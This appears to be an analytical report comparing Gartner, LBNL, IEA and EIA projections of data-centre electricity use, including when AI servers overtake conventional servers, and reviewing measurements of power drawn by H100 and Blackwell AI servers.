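Even on these cautious assumptions, AI servers use much more electricity than conventional servers in 2026. They most likely overtook them in 2025. The United States had at most 26.7 million conventional servers in 2024, about a tenth fewer than it will have in 2030. Reducing the 68 TWh in proportion gives about 61 TWh for conventional servers in 2024 and 63 TWh in 2025. AI servers would have used at least 40 TWh in 2024 and at least 67 TWh in 2025. An earlier date is possible if conventional servers each used much less electricity in 2024 than they will in 2030.

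Gartner forecasts that 2027 will be the first full year in which AI servers use more electricity than conventional servers worldwide, two years later than Smith and colleagues estimate for the United States. The United States could plausibly be that far ahead, since the largest AI companies have built the most there. Part of the gap may come from differences in counting, because Smith and colleagues include AI servers without accelerators and assign all the world's custom AI chips to the United States.

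### The gap between LBNL's and Gartner's American figures

Tom's Hardware and TechRadar attribute to Gartner an estimate that American data centers will use 204 TWh in 2026. LBNL's growth rates imply 302 TWh, and the difference of 98 TWh is large for a year that is nearly over. The United States accounts for 36% of Gartner's worldwide total of 565 TWh if the lower figure is right and 53% if the higher one is.

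Much of the gap probably comes from different starting levels in 2024. If Gartner expects American use to grow as fast as world use, its figure for 2026 implies only about 140 TWh in 2024, compared with LBNL's 192 TWh. Applying Gartner's world growth rates to the 192 TWh gives 280 TWh for 2026, so LBNL's faster growth accounts for only 22 TWh of the gap. Alternatively, Gartner may also start near 192 TWh and expect growth of just 6% over two years, but that is hard to believe during a building boom.

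Other estimates for 2024 are closer to LBNL's. Mytton lists 183 TWh from the IEA and 177 to 192 TWh from EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. EPRI's is the more useful check because it comes from data on construction projects instead of server shipments. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) puts data centers at 4% to 5% of American electricity use "today". If "today" means 2026, that share fits 204 TWh better than 302 TWh, but it also matches EPRI's range for 2024, so it may describe that year instead.

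Gartner's starting level could be lower because it covers fewer kinds of sites. LBNL counts everything from network closets and office server rooms to the largest cloud sites, and estimates that 26% of servers were outside large commercial facilities in 2023. Removing a quarter of the 192 TWh would leave 144 TWh, close to the 140 TWh that Gartner's figure implies. However, there is no direct evidence that Gartner leaves out small sites. Cryptocurrency mining cannot explain the difference, because LBNL excludes it and adding it would widen the gap.

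Tom's Hardware gives 68 TWh for American "AI data centers" in 2026. If that figure is actually for AI servers, and if cooling and other infrastructure take the same share as in Gartner's world table, conventional servers would use about 66 TWh, almost the same as LBNL's maximum of 68 TWh. Nearly all of the gap between the two estimates would then be in AI servers, where LBNL's figure is at least 40 TWh higher, and in storage, networking and cooling.

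LBNL's and Gartner's estimates for AI servers may differ because they use different shipment data. LBNL relies on data from IDC and Omdia, while Gartner makes its own forecasts of server sales. Even IDC and Omdia disagree on custom chips, with Omdia counting many more worldwide, possibly because it includes chips for work other than AI.

A difference in assumed utilization is a weaker explanation. An AI server draws a fifth of its rated power even when idle, which limits how far lower utilization can reduce its electricity use. To bring LBNL's 108 TWh for AI servers down to 68 TWh, average utilization across training and inference would have to fall from roughly 36% to 8%. Gartner may also assume lower operating or idle power, but it publishes neither figure.

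Smith and colleagues almost certainly overstate the number of custom chips in the United States. IDC estimates only the worldwide number and uses it as its American forecast too, although Google rents out chips in places including Taiwan, Hong Kong and the Netherlands. In the High ASIC case, adding 15% more custom chips raises electricity use in 2030 by 15 TWh, so all custom chips account for about 100 TWh that year. AI servers use roughly a third as much electricity in 2026 as in 2030, which suggests about 30 TWh for custom chips in 2026. If a third of those chips were abroad, the American total would fall by only 10 TWh.

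Correcting the PUE problem would subtract about another 15 TWh. With both changes, LBNL's figure for 2026 would be roughly 275 TWh, still far above 204 TWh. The lower figure therefore looks too low for all American data centers, though it could be reasonable for a narrower group of them. S&P Global's data also suggest that it is too low for the whole country. The 64.4 GW of grid power that S&P Global reports for American data centers in 2025 includes some cryptocurrency mining, but it is 62% of the 104 GW that Gartner gives for the whole world.

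### Weak points of the method

LBNL publishes its formulas, but only customers of IDC and Omdia can check the shipment data used in them. Those data are themselves estimates. Analysts often start by dividing a chip maker's revenue by an estimated average price. Revenue of $100 billion, for instance, implies 3.3 million chips at an average price of $30,000 but 2.5 million at $40,000. Custom chips are the hardest to count because the companies that make them usually report only combined revenue, and the companies that use them rarely say how many they have.

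Recent forecasts of accelerator shipments in 2030 are as low as half those LBNL used in its previous report, while revenue forecasts have risen. Buyers are choosing fewer, more powerful and more expensive chips, and IDC has changed the unit it counts in. The forecast number of chips can therefore fall sharply without expected electricity use falling as much. Buyers order only six months to two years ahead, so the shipments used in the 649 TWh estimate for 2030 are mostly projections.

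The figures for inference are even less certain. In 2024, LBNL assumed that inference servers ran at 40% utilization. Smith and colleagues cut this to 20% after several industry experts told them 40% was too high, and they say there are still no data to verify either number. Laboratory tests can measure how much power a server draws at a given load, but not how busy companies keep their servers.

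Experts also disagree about idle power. Some told Smith and colleagues that it could reach 50% of rated power, because operators keep servers more active so that they respond faster. A hardware designer at a chip maker supported a figure of 20%, but did not confirm that it holds once customers change the settings. With idle power at 50% and utilization at 20%, the H100 server would average 5.5 kW, which is 80% more than in the reference case and outside the range of LBNL's cases.

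AI agents make utilization harder to predict, because one request can set off many calls to a model, as Mytton points out. Agents also add to demand for conventional servers, but Smith and colleagues keep the number of those servers the same in every case. Their data also date from before IDC raised its forecasts in October 2026.

The method also leaves out limits on electricity supply. LBNL's model treats every shipped server as running until the end of its assumed lifetime. If a company receives servers in January but waits until July for a grid connection, the model counts half a year of electricity that nobody used. According to Tom's Hardware, Gartner's forecast allows for delayed and cancelled projects, which could explain another part of the gap between the two.

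Smith and colleagues calculate how much grid capacity their forecast would need. Annual use of 649 TWh is an average of 74 GW, and they assume that data centers use about half the capacity of their grid connections, almost the same load factor as in Gartner's figures. American data centers would then need 148 GW of connections in 2030, which means adding an average of 17.4 GW a year from 2024. The researchers do not estimate whether utilities can provide that much.

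## How the IEA and EIA projections compare with Gartner's

Smith and colleagues cover only the United States, so their estimate cannot be used to check Gartner's worldwide figure. Readers often compare Gartner's projections with those of the IEA and the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The IEA, which advises governments, publishes projections for the whole world. The EIA is the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, and its projections cover the United States.

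The three organizations write for different readers. Gartner gives technology managers and suppliers a single expected figure for each year. The IEA writes mainly for governments and energy companies. *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of the IEA's April 2025 report *Energy and AI*, notes that a company can have a data center running in two to three years, while power plants and grids take longer to plan and build. The decision to approve a power station has consequences for decades, so the IEA publishes several cases alongside its central projection. The EIA's long-term outlook is even less of a forecast, because the agency describes its cases as alternative futures, not predictions.

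### The IEA's current projection

The IEA's newest figure comes from its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November. In the outlook's Stated Policies Scenario, data centers could use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Kitson (2026) gives the same figure in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* and describes it as double the current level.

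The outlook contains three main scenarios. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, explains that the Current Policies Scenario includes only policies that governments have already passed or brought into force. The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet brought into force. The net-zero scenario works backwards from a 1.5°C limit on warming in 2100 to what countries would have to do. The 1,000 TWh figure therefore depends on assumptions about policy, although demand for AI is probably a larger source of uncertainty for data centers.

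The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* had projected in April 2026 that use would rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. The IEA's projection a year earlier was 945 TWh. The increase from 950 to about 1,000 TWh could be a small upward revision or partly rounding. Reaching 1,000 TWh requires average growth of 15.6% a year from 2025, compared with 14.4% for 950 TWh. Evans reports that the outlook's main scenarios changed little from the previous year's, despite the oil and gas crisis around the Strait of Hormuz.

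Kitson reports that the outlook also projects a 70% rise in data centers' carbon dioxide emissions by 2030. Since electricity use doubles, emissions per kilowatt-hour would fall by about 15%. The energy sources differ by region. Natural gas supplies around 60% of the electricity for large American data centers in 2030, and coal supplies nearly half for AI data centers in China. In the European Union, renewable sources meet around 70% of data centers' needs.

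### Where the two world projections part

Gartner's projection starts below the IEA's and ends above it. The table's IEA values for 2026 and 2027 are interpolated, assuming a constant percentage growth rate.

| | 2024 (TWh) | 2025 (TWh) | 2026 (TWh) | 2027 (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) | Average growth from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | 387 | 447 | 565 | 702 | over 1,200 | 22% |
| IEA | 415 | 485 | 561 | 648 | about 1,000 | 16% |

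The two paths converge to within 1% in 2026, so even a perfect measurement of this year's total would not show which organization's 2030 projection is more accurate. They diverge in 2027, when Gartner expects data centers' electricity use to rise by 137 TWh, compared with 87 TWh on the IEA's path.

Gartner's 2025 figure could be lower than the IEA's because Gartner may leave out some small company sites. The IEA counts companies' own data centers, sites that rent space to many customers, and the hyperscalers' sites. The 38 TWh difference is only 8% of the IEA's figure, so it could also come from different estimates of the same machines. A narrower scope can't explain why Gartner's 2030 figure is higher than the IEA's, and adding any omitted sites would widen that gap.

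Gartner's table has no line for storage or networking, but in *Energy demand from AI*, the IEA estimates that storage uses around 5% of data center electricity and networking up to 5%. Together, that would be up to 57 TWh of Gartner's 565 TWh for 2026. If Gartner counts all of that equipment as infrastructure, its figures imply a PUE of about 1.32, well below the upper limit of 1.53.

The larger disagreement is about growth. In April the IEA projected that AI-focused data centers would use about 465 TWh in 2030. Out of a total of 950 TWh, that leaves 485 TWh for conventional data centers. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of slides presented for the IEA in June (Kauf, 2026), shows conventional data centers growing 40% between 2025 and 2030, which implies that they used about 346 TWh in 2025. The total for all data centers that year was, by coincidence, also 485 TWh, so AI-focused ones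 would have used about 139 TWh.

Gartner hasn't divided its June figure for 2030 between AI and conventional servers, but a rough estimate is possible. If conventional servers' electricity use keeps growing at 2.4% a year after 2027, it will reach 215 TWh in 2030. If servers also account for the same share of the total as in 2027, AI servers will use about 570 TWh, or 47% of the 1,200 TWh total. This is consistent with the "close to half" that Tom's Hardware reports. The next table divides infrastructure's electricity use in proportion to server use.

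| Increase from 2025 to 2030 | Gartner (TWh) | IEA (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, including cooling and other infrastructure | 724 | 326 |
| Conventional, including cooling and other infrastructure | 29 | 139 |
| Added by the November outlook, not divided | – | 50 |
| Total | 753 | 515 |

The two projections differ more on AI than they do in total, because the IEA expects much more growth in conventional computing than Gartner does. The IEA's rows describe whole facilities, so some of its 139 TWh of conventional growth is probably for AI servers in ordinary data centers. Even if half of that growth and all of the undivided 50 TWh were counted as AI, the IEA's AI growth would be only about 446 TWh.

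The recent jump in shipments of conventional servers supports the IEA's higher projection for their electricity use. But raising Gartner's figure for these servers would put its total even further above the IEA's.

### Growth of 50% or 84% in 2025

The IEA reports that electricity use by AI-focused data centers grew 50% in 2025, while Gartner puts that year's growth for AI servers at 84%. The two categories are easy to confuse because their names are similar. Kauf adds to the confusion by calling the IEA's category "AI-optimised" data centers, which is almost Gartner's name for its servers.

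The IEA counts whole facilities devoted mainly to AI, while Gartner counts only AI servers, wherever they are.

The two increases are similar in terawatt-hours, but only the IEA's includes cooling. If AI-focused data centers used about 139 TWh in 2025, growth of 50% added 46 TWh, compared with 43 TWh for Gartner's AI servers. With a proportional share of infrastructure included, Gartner's figure for AI servers rises from 82 TWh in 2024 to 147 TWh in 2025, an increase of 65 TWh, or 79%. Cooling therefore explains only about five percentage points of the difference in growth.

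Non-AI work at the same sites could explain more of the difference, because slower growth in that work would lower a facility's overall growth. If that work's electricity use did not grow at all, it would have had to make up about 37% of the facilities' 2024 electricity use to turn a 79% rise in AI electricity into a 50% rise overall. That share seems high for sites built or converted mainly for AI. AI servers may instead have spread especially fast through ordinary data centers, where the IEA's category doesn't count them. Some of the difference is probably a real disagreement about how quickly AI's electricity use grew.

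### When AI servers take the lead in the IEA's base case

The IEA's April 2025 projections by server type are more useful for comparison with Gartner's forecast than its projections by facility. In its central projection, the Base Case, the IEA expected electricity use to grow 30% a year for accelerated servers and 9% for conventional servers from 2024 to 2030. Accelerated servers would account for "almost half" of the total increase of 530 TWh in data centre electricity use, and conventional servers for around 20%.

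Together, a growth rate and an amount of growth give the starting level:

Use in 2024 = increase by 2030 ÷ (growth factor over six years − 1)

At 30% growth a year, accelerated servers use 4.83 times as much electricity after six years. If "almost half" means 48%, their use rises by 254 TWh, which implies about 66 TWh in 2024 (254 ÷ 3.83). Conventional servers' use grows by a factor of 1.68, adding 106 TWh, which implies about 157 TWh in 2024.

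| Year | IEA, accelerated servers (TWh) | IEA, conventional servers (TWh) | Gartner, AI servers (TWh) | Gartner, conventional servers (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 66 | 157 | 52 | 191 |
| 2025 | 86 | 171 | 95 | 193 |
| 2026 | 112 | 186 | 175 | 195 |
| 2027 | 146 | 203 | 258 | 200 |
| 2028 | 190 | 221 | – | – |
| 2029 | 247 | 241 | – | – |
| 2030 | 321 | 263 | – | – |

So in the IEA's base case, AI servers overtake conventional servers in 2029, two years later than in Gartner's forecast. Their lead that year is only 6 TWh, and rounding in the IEA's shares could easily produce an error that large. The IEA says that servers account for around 60% of electricity use in modern data centers. If that share applied to the full 415 TWh in 2024, conventional servers would have used about 183 TWh that year, and AI servers would overtake them in 2030.

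Gartner's and the IEA's projections for 2027 differ by only 3 TWh for conventional servers, but by 112 TWh for AI servers. AI servers overtake conventional servers later in the IEA's projection almost entirely because it has AI servers' electricity use growing more slowly.

The IEA's server figures are 20 months old, and AI electricity use grew faster in 2025 than the average rate in those figures. If accelerated servers' use grew 50% that year, as it did for AI-focused data centers, and 30% a year afterwards, it would reach 219 TWh in 2028, almost level with conventional servers at 221 TWh. To overtake conventional servers before 2028, accelerated servers' use would also have to grow well over 30% a year in 2026 and 2027, as Gartner expects.

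AI overtakes conventional computing later when whole data centers are counted instead of just servers. In the IEA's April 2026 projection, AI-focused data centers still use 20 TWh less electricity than conventional ones in 2030, and would pass them in 2031 if each kept growing at its projected rate. The November outlook adds 50 TWh, which could move the crossover to 2030, but only if AI-focused data centers account for more than 35 TWh of the increase.

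### The IEA's other cases and the limits on growth

In 2025 the IEA published three cases alongside its Base Case. The Lift-Off Case assumes that people and companies adopt AI faster and that suppliers of chips and energy equipment keep up. The High Efficiency Case assumes the same demand for AI as the Base Case but lower electricity use, because software, hardware and buildings are more efficient. The Headwinds Case assumes slower adoption, local bottlenecks and tight supply chains.

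| Case | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Use in 2035 (TWh) | Share of world electricity in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | about 1,250 | over 1,700 | 4.4% |
| Base | 945 | nearly 1,200 | about 3% |
| High Efficiency | – | about 970 | 2.6% |
| Headwinds | 670 | about 700 | under 2% |

The 2030 figure for Headwinds comes from the Cyprus Mail (2025). The 2030 figure for Lift-Off comes from the IEA's statement that electricity use triples between 2024 and 2030 in that case. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gives most of the 2035 figures and puts Lift-Off about 45% above the Base Case.

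In the IEA's Headwinds case, electricity use still grows by more than 60% from 2024 to 2030, then levels off because more efficient equipment offsets most of the extra computing work. The IEA compares this with a similar period in the early 2010s.

Gartner's forecast of over 1,200 TWh in 2030 is close to Lift-Off, the highest of the IEA's four scenarios from 2025. The IEA's Base Case reaches about the same level in 2035, five years later than Gartner expects.

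In April 2026 the IEA judged that equipment shortages and slow grid connections had made the higher-growth scenarios less likely before 2030, despite a boom in investment. It sees more room for high growth after 2030, once suppliers have expanded. It kept its four cases but moved Lift-Off closer to the Base Case for the next few years. It also made Headwinds and High Efficiency diverge from the Base Case later than before, because investment is strong and people are adopting AI agents and other uses that need more electricity.

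Tom's Hardware reports that Gartner's forecast allows for shortages and delays, so it may account for these limits. The two organizations could have considered the same obstacles but disagreed about how soon companies will overcome them.

The supply of memory chips could limit the faster growth that Gartner forecasts. AI accelerators need a special kind of fast memory, and the IEA cites analysts who estimate that current production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. Gartner expects AI servers to use 83 TWh more in 2027 than in 2026, an average of 9.5 GW. Smith and colleagues' assumptions imply that AI servers draw about 38% of their rated power on average in 2026. At that share, the extra 83 TWh would require about 25 GW of additional servers, which would use all of that memory and leave none for replacing old servers. Gartner's figure is easier to reach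 if AI servers draw more than 38% of their rated power.

Spending, however, makes the IEA's projection look cautious. The IEA reports that the largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025 and expects this to rise a further 75% in 2026, to more than $700 billion, largely for data centers. Yet it estimates that all data center investment will total $3.9 trillion from 2026 to 2030. If these companies' $700 billion were the only investment in 2026, growth of less than 6% a year after that would be enough to reach the total.

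The increase in electricity use that Gartner forecasts is about 1.6 times the increase in the IEA's April projection. At the same cost per terawatt-hour, it would require about $6.3 trillion in spending, which would have to grow 30% a year after 2026. That is fast, but much slower than the growth in 2026. Rising prices weaken the comparison, because memory and other components now cost far more and each dollar buys less computing hardware. The IEA also warns that companies can no longer pay for all of this spending from their own funds, so its growth depends on what lenders and investors expect AI to earn.

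### What the United States contributes to the gap

In its 2025 Base Case, the IEA expected the United States and China to account for nearly 80% of global growth in data center electricity use to 2030. It projected that American use would rise by about 240 TWh, or 130%, and Chinese use by about 175 TWh, or 170%. Those figures imply that American data centers used roughly 185 TWh in 2024 and would use roughly 425 TWh in 2030.

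Smith and colleagues' estimate of 192 TWh for 2024 is close to the IEA's, but their projection of 649 TWh for 2030 is 224 TWh higher. Adding that difference to the IEA's current world projection gives about 1,224 TWh, which is almost exactly Gartner's figure, so a higher estimate for one country would be enough to explain the difference between the IEA and Gartner.

Gartner probably does not reach its total this way. Tom's Hardware gives a figure of 204 TWh for the United States in 2026, which is lower than the 244 TWh on the IEA's path. If the 204 TWh figure is Gartner's, either Gartner expects American growth to speed up sharply after 2026, or its higher world total comes from other countries.

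### The EIA's American projections

The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026*, published in April, projects American energy supply and use to 2050. In its cases, data center servers use between 446 and 818 TWh in 2050. Each case follows from a particular set of assumptions, and the agency does not say which one it expects.

The EIA's figures aren't directly comparable with Gartner's 1,200 TWh, because they cover only servers in the United States in 2050, while Gartner's covers whole data centers worldwide in 2030. The upper end of the EIA's range, 818 TWh, is therefore not evidence that the EIA expects slower growth than Gartner. In Smith and colleagues' projection for 2030, data centers use 1.53 times as much electricity as their servers alone. At that ratio, the EIA's range would be about 680 to 1,250 TWh for all American data centers in 2050, with the upper end coincidentally close to Gartner's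 worldwide figure for 2030.

Comparing the EIA's projections with those of Smith and colleagues is fairer, since both cover American servers. Smith and colleagues' projection implies about 425 TWh in 2030. The EIA's lowest figure for 2050 is 5% above that, and its highest would require growth of 3.3% a year from 2030 to 2050. Smith and colleagues project that total use will grow 18% a year between 2028 and 2030.

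If Smith and colleagues' projection is right, the EIA's lowest case implies that growth in servers' electricity use nearly stops after 2030. This could happen if efficiency improves fast enough, because owners who keep servers for five years would replace the whole fleet four times between 2030 and 2050. Alternatively, the EIA may expect much lower use in 2030 than Smith and colleagues do, or count fewer machines as data center servers. The EIA's range for 2050 doesn't show which explanation is correct, and it gives little indication of when AI servers will use more electricity than conventional ones.

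The EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* is closer to what Gartner publishes. It is updated every month, and the late 2026 editions run to the end of 2027, the year by which Gartner expects AI servers to use more electricity than conventional ones. The EIA forecasts electricity sales to broad groups of customers, and most data centers belong to the commercial group, together with offices, shops and hospitals. The forecast can therefore help check the size of the increase, but not the division between AI and conventional servers. Smith and colleagues' figures show an increase of about 81 TWh a year between 2026 and 2028, around 2% of the electricity the United States used in 2024. An increase that large should be visible in national sales unless other customers cut their use.

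### The projections side by side

Growth rates in the table are yearly averages from the base year to 2030. The EIA's row gives its range for 2050, and the other rows have no comparable figure.

| Source | Date | Area | Scope | Base year (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | June 2026 | World | All data center electricity | 447 in 2025 | over 1,200 | 22% |
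| IEA, Stated Policies Scenario | November 2026 | World | All data center electricity | 485 in 2025 | about 1,000 | 16% |
| IEA, Base Case | April 2026 | World | All data center electricity | 485 in 2025 | 950 | 14% |
| IEA, Lift-Off Case | April 2025 | World | All data center electricity | 415 in 2024 | about 1,250 | 20% |
| IEA, Headwinds Case | April 2025 | World | All data center electricity | 415 in 2024 | 670 | 8% |
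| IEA, Base Case | April 2025 | United States | All data center electricity | about 185 in 2024 | about 425 | 15% |
| Smith and colleagues | 2026 | United States | All data center electricity, including small sites | 192 in 2024 | 649 | 23% |
| EIA, *Annual Energy Outlook* | April 2026 | United States | Servers only | – | 446 to 818 in 2050 | – |

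## Measurements of how much power AI servers draw

The accuracy of forecasts based on server numbers depends on the power draw they assume per server. Researchers have tested such assumptions by metering running AI servers, mostly ones with Nvidia's H100. The H100 and the closely related H200 made up most of the GPUs shipped in 2024.

### Rated power and actual draw

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the power drawn by one server with eight H100 GPUs at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The server is rated at 10.2 kilowatts (kW). The readings came from the unit that supplies power to the rack, so they include the server's CPUs, memory and fans as well as its GPUs.

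The researchers trained an image classifier twice, first with small batches of images and then with large ones. They also trained a language model, Llama 2, to answer questions about pictures, and ran stress tests designed to keep the chips as busy as possible.

| Workload | Median power (kW) | Share of rated power | Accelerator utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 | 18% | – |
| Image classifier, small batches | 4.68 | 46% | 36% |
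| Image classifier, large batches | 6.26 | 61% | 77% |
| Llama 2 | 7.92 | 78% | 93% |
| Stress test, accelerators only | 7.97 | 78% | 100% |
| Stress test, accelerators and CPUs | 8.43 | 83% | 100% |

The server never drew more than 8.48 kW, because its components rarely all draw their maximum power at the same time. Engineers still need the rated power to choose cables and circuit breakers.

A server that draws more power can use less electricity for the same job if it finishes sooner. Training the image classifier took 123 kilowatt-hours with small batches and 30 with large ones, because large batches cut the training time from 27 hours to about 5.

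One server may draw power differently from many working together, so *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined the Brookhaven readings with published benchmark data from Sustainable Metal Cloud, which had trained models on groups of up to 64 similar servers. Across nine workloads, average draw ranged from 4.6 to 7.8 kW per server, or 45% to 76% of rated power. Energy estimates based on the server's rated power were off by 37% on average. Estimates based only on the accelerators' rated power, which leaves out the rest of the server, were off by 27% on average.

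The researchers reduced the error to about 11% with a formula that predicts power from the amount of computing:

Average power = idle power + β × log(x) ÷ (α + log(x))

Here x is the number of calculations each server does in one training step, and α sets how quickly power rises with x. As x grows, the last part of the formula approaches β, so power levels off. For language models, β is 6.89 kW, which puts the maximum at about 8.75 kW, below the rated 10.2 kW.

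Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips draw a wider range of power. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) reports tests of servers with eight B200 or eight B300 chips, rated at 1,000 and 1,100 watts per chip, respectively. Smith and colleagues use the B300 as a stand-in for future high-end GPUs. On one image model, both chips drew at least 95% of their rated power. On another, the B300 drew only 36%, apparently because it was often idle between many small calculations. Software not yet tuned for the new chip may be part of the cause.

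Zand and colleagues took their readings from sensors on the accelerator boards, which do not measure the whole server's power. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a study of a server with two smaller Blackwell GPUs, lists what such readings leave out, including fans, storage drives, the baseboard and losses in the power supply.

Companies can also limit their chips to less than their rated power. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt (MW) Meta site with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 accelerators. Each can draw 1,200 watts, but Meta planned for a limit of 960 watts and raised it to 1,020 after testing. In Meta's simulations, lowering the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts reduced each chip's performance by about 5% and its power by a sixth. Since the site's total power is fixed, Meta can use the saved power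 to run more chips and get about 9% more work from the cluster.

Meta budgets 49.2 kW for a rack of 36 accelerators that could draw 72.1 kW with every component at its maximum. The budget is 68% of the maximum, close to the 70% of rated power that LBNL assumes for an AI server under heavy load. It allows for demanding training jobs, so the average over a year should be lower. Ardestani and colleagues found that readings from the racks' own power supplies are consistently higher than the power the racks draw, which would inflate any estimate that uses those readings uncorrected.

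### Training and inference

A busy inference server can draw as much power as a server training a model. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure*, tested both kinds of work at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. They used servers whose four H100s and two CPUs have a combined rated power of 3.52 kW, and read the chips' power ten times a second. For training, they adapted a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to new data and trained the image generator Stable Diffusion. For inference, they sent programming and conversation requests to Llama 3 at different rates.

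At 25 requests per second, an inference server drew about 2.8 kW, or 80% of the chips' rated power. Higher request rates barely raised the power but made users wait longer. The large difference between annual estimates for training and inference therefore comes mostly from how much of the time the servers are busy.

Vercellino and colleagues used their measurements to simulate a year at a 10 MW training site and a 1 MW inference site. The table shows each site's average power as a share of the chips' rated power. For comparison, the last column shows the share given by LBNL's average-power formula with its standard values for operating and idle power.

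| Average share of servers in use | Training site | Inference site | LBNL's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 26% | 30% |
| 40% | 36% | 39% | 40% |
| 60% | 47% | 53% | 50% |
| 80% | 59% | 66% | 60% |

The simulations support LBNL's formula fairly well, although they define utilization as the share of servers in use, while LBNL defines it as how hard each server works. The largest relative gap is at 20% utilization, where most of the simulated servers are idle. The simulations assume that an idle server draws 420 watts, or 12% of the chips' rated power. The 420-watt figure comes from servers with no work and leaves out fans and other components.

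### The dispute over idle power

Computer chips draw some power even when idle. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) calls this static power, as opposed to dynamic power, which depends on the chip's activity. The Brookhaven measurement of 18% is the main evidence for LBNL's idle share of 20%. Some of the experts Smith and colleagues consulted suggested up to 50% for live services.

*The Model Parking Tax* (Vadari, 2026) reports one reason why servers kept ready for quick replies draw more power. An H100 drew 72 watts with no program loaded and 122 watts after a program opened a connection to it. When the connection opened, the chip's clock speed jumped from 345 to 1,980 megahertz and stayed there, even though the chip had no work to do. The size of the model in the chip's memory made no measurable difference to the power drawn. Among 14 H100s in a working cluster, those without a program averaged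 75 watts and those with one averaged 146. An H100 that is ready to work therefore draws 17% to 21% of its rated 700 watts, compared with about 10% when empty.

Operators keep models loaded between requests because reloading them takes time. A fairly small model took 30 seconds to load onto an H100, far too long for someone waiting for a chatbot to reply. Unloading a model also saves electricity only if the next request is far enough away, which Vadari puts at about four and a half minutes for a large model that takes 45 seconds to reload.

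Loading a model does not by itself raise a server's idle power to 50% of its rated power. Adding Vadari's increase of 50 to 71 watts per chip to the idle Brookhaven server's power gives 2.3 to 2.4 kW, or 22% to 24% of its rated power. At 50%, the idle server would draw 5.1 kW, more than it drew when training the image classifier with small batches.

Eight empty H100s would account for only about 0.6 kW of the Brookhaven server's 1.86 kW idle power, so other components use about two-thirds of it. Settings that keep the CPUs or fans running faster could therefore raise idle power, but none of these studies measured by how much. The experts may also have been thinking of servers that still handle a few requests.

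The idle share also varies by chip. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports that an L40S, a smaller Nvidia chip, drew about 110 watts, or 31% of its rated power, while a loaded program did nothing, and about 35 watts after the program ended. The researchers also replayed traffic patterns from commercial AI services on these chips. Periods with a model loaded but almost no activity accounted for 7% to 65% of the chips' energy use, depending on the pattern. Slowing idle chips down and sending requests to fewer chips can reduce this waste, but both made replies slower.

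The measurements therefore support an idle share of 20% to 25% for H100 servers with a model loaded, and perhaps 30% for servers with some other chips. If the simulated inference site kept models loaded on its idle servers, its average power at 20% use would rise from 26% to about 31% of rated power, which is almost exactly the result of LBNL's formula. An idle share of 50% is possible in some services, but no published measurement supports it.

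### Fast swings in power

During training, accelerators work on parts of the same calculation and then stop to exchange results. They often stop together, so power can drop across the whole cluster at once. When Vercellino and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on 16 servers, the chips' total power swung between about 12 and 48 kW.

Newkirk and colleagues estimate that the power drawn by a cluster of 80,000 accelerators could swing by about 24 MW, or 300 watts per accelerator, within 20 milliseconds. Their readings were at least two seconds apart, so they could not have observed changes that fast. Even slower swings of that size can be difficult for a local grid to handle, because power plants have to match demand from moment to moment.

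Meta reduces the swings by giving its accelerators meaningless calculations when the real work pauses. These calculations can draw up to 800 watts per accelerator and slow training by less than 3%. The swings have little effect on annual electricity use, which depends on average power, but the extra calculations raise that average.

### What a 20% error would do to the crossing

If AI servers draw 20% less power than Gartner assumed, and everything else in its forecast is right, they will use 206 TWh in 2027 instead of 258 TWh. The table also shows the effect of a 20% higher draw. The dates in the last column are based on the assumption of steady change from one mid-year to the next.

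| Actual draw of AI servers | AI servers, 2026 (TWh) | AI servers, 2027 (TWh) | Lead over conventional servers, 2027 (TWh) | When AI servers' rate of use takes the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% lower than assumed | 140 | 206 | 6 | Late May 2027 |
| As assumed | 175 | 258 | 58 | Early October 2026 |
| 20% higher than assumed | 210 | 310 | 110 | Early May 2026 |

With the lower draw, AI servers overtake conventional servers almost eight months later, but 2027 is still the first full year in which they use more electricity. An error of about 23% would eliminate their lead that year. With the higher draw, AI servers would already use more than conventional servers over 2026 as a whole.

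The error would have a larger effect on total electricity use because servers that draw less power also need less cooling. If AI servers drew 20% less power and the electricity used by infrastructure fell in proportion, Gartner's 2027 total for all data centers would fall from 702 to about 623 TWh.

The date when AI servers overtake conventional servers in electricity use also depends on how much power conventional servers draw, which none of these studies measured. If Gartner overestimated the electricity use of both kinds of server by 20%, its totals would be too high but the date would stay the same.

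### What laboratory tests cannot show

The tests don't measure how busy millions of servers are over a year, and they use publicly available models on a few kinds of hardware. Newkirk and colleagues note that companies train their largest models on tens of thousands of accelerators, which may behave differently from the groups of up to 64 servers in their data.

Records from working clusters come closer to real use, but they vary widely. Lei and colleagues monitored 756 accelerators at a university for 31 days and found that the chips used 41.6% of the energy they would have used at full rated power. LBNL's assumptions imply a similar share, about 38%, for AI servers in 2026. However, most of the university's chips were smaller models than the ones AI companies mainly buy, and the 41.6% figure leaves out the rest of each server.

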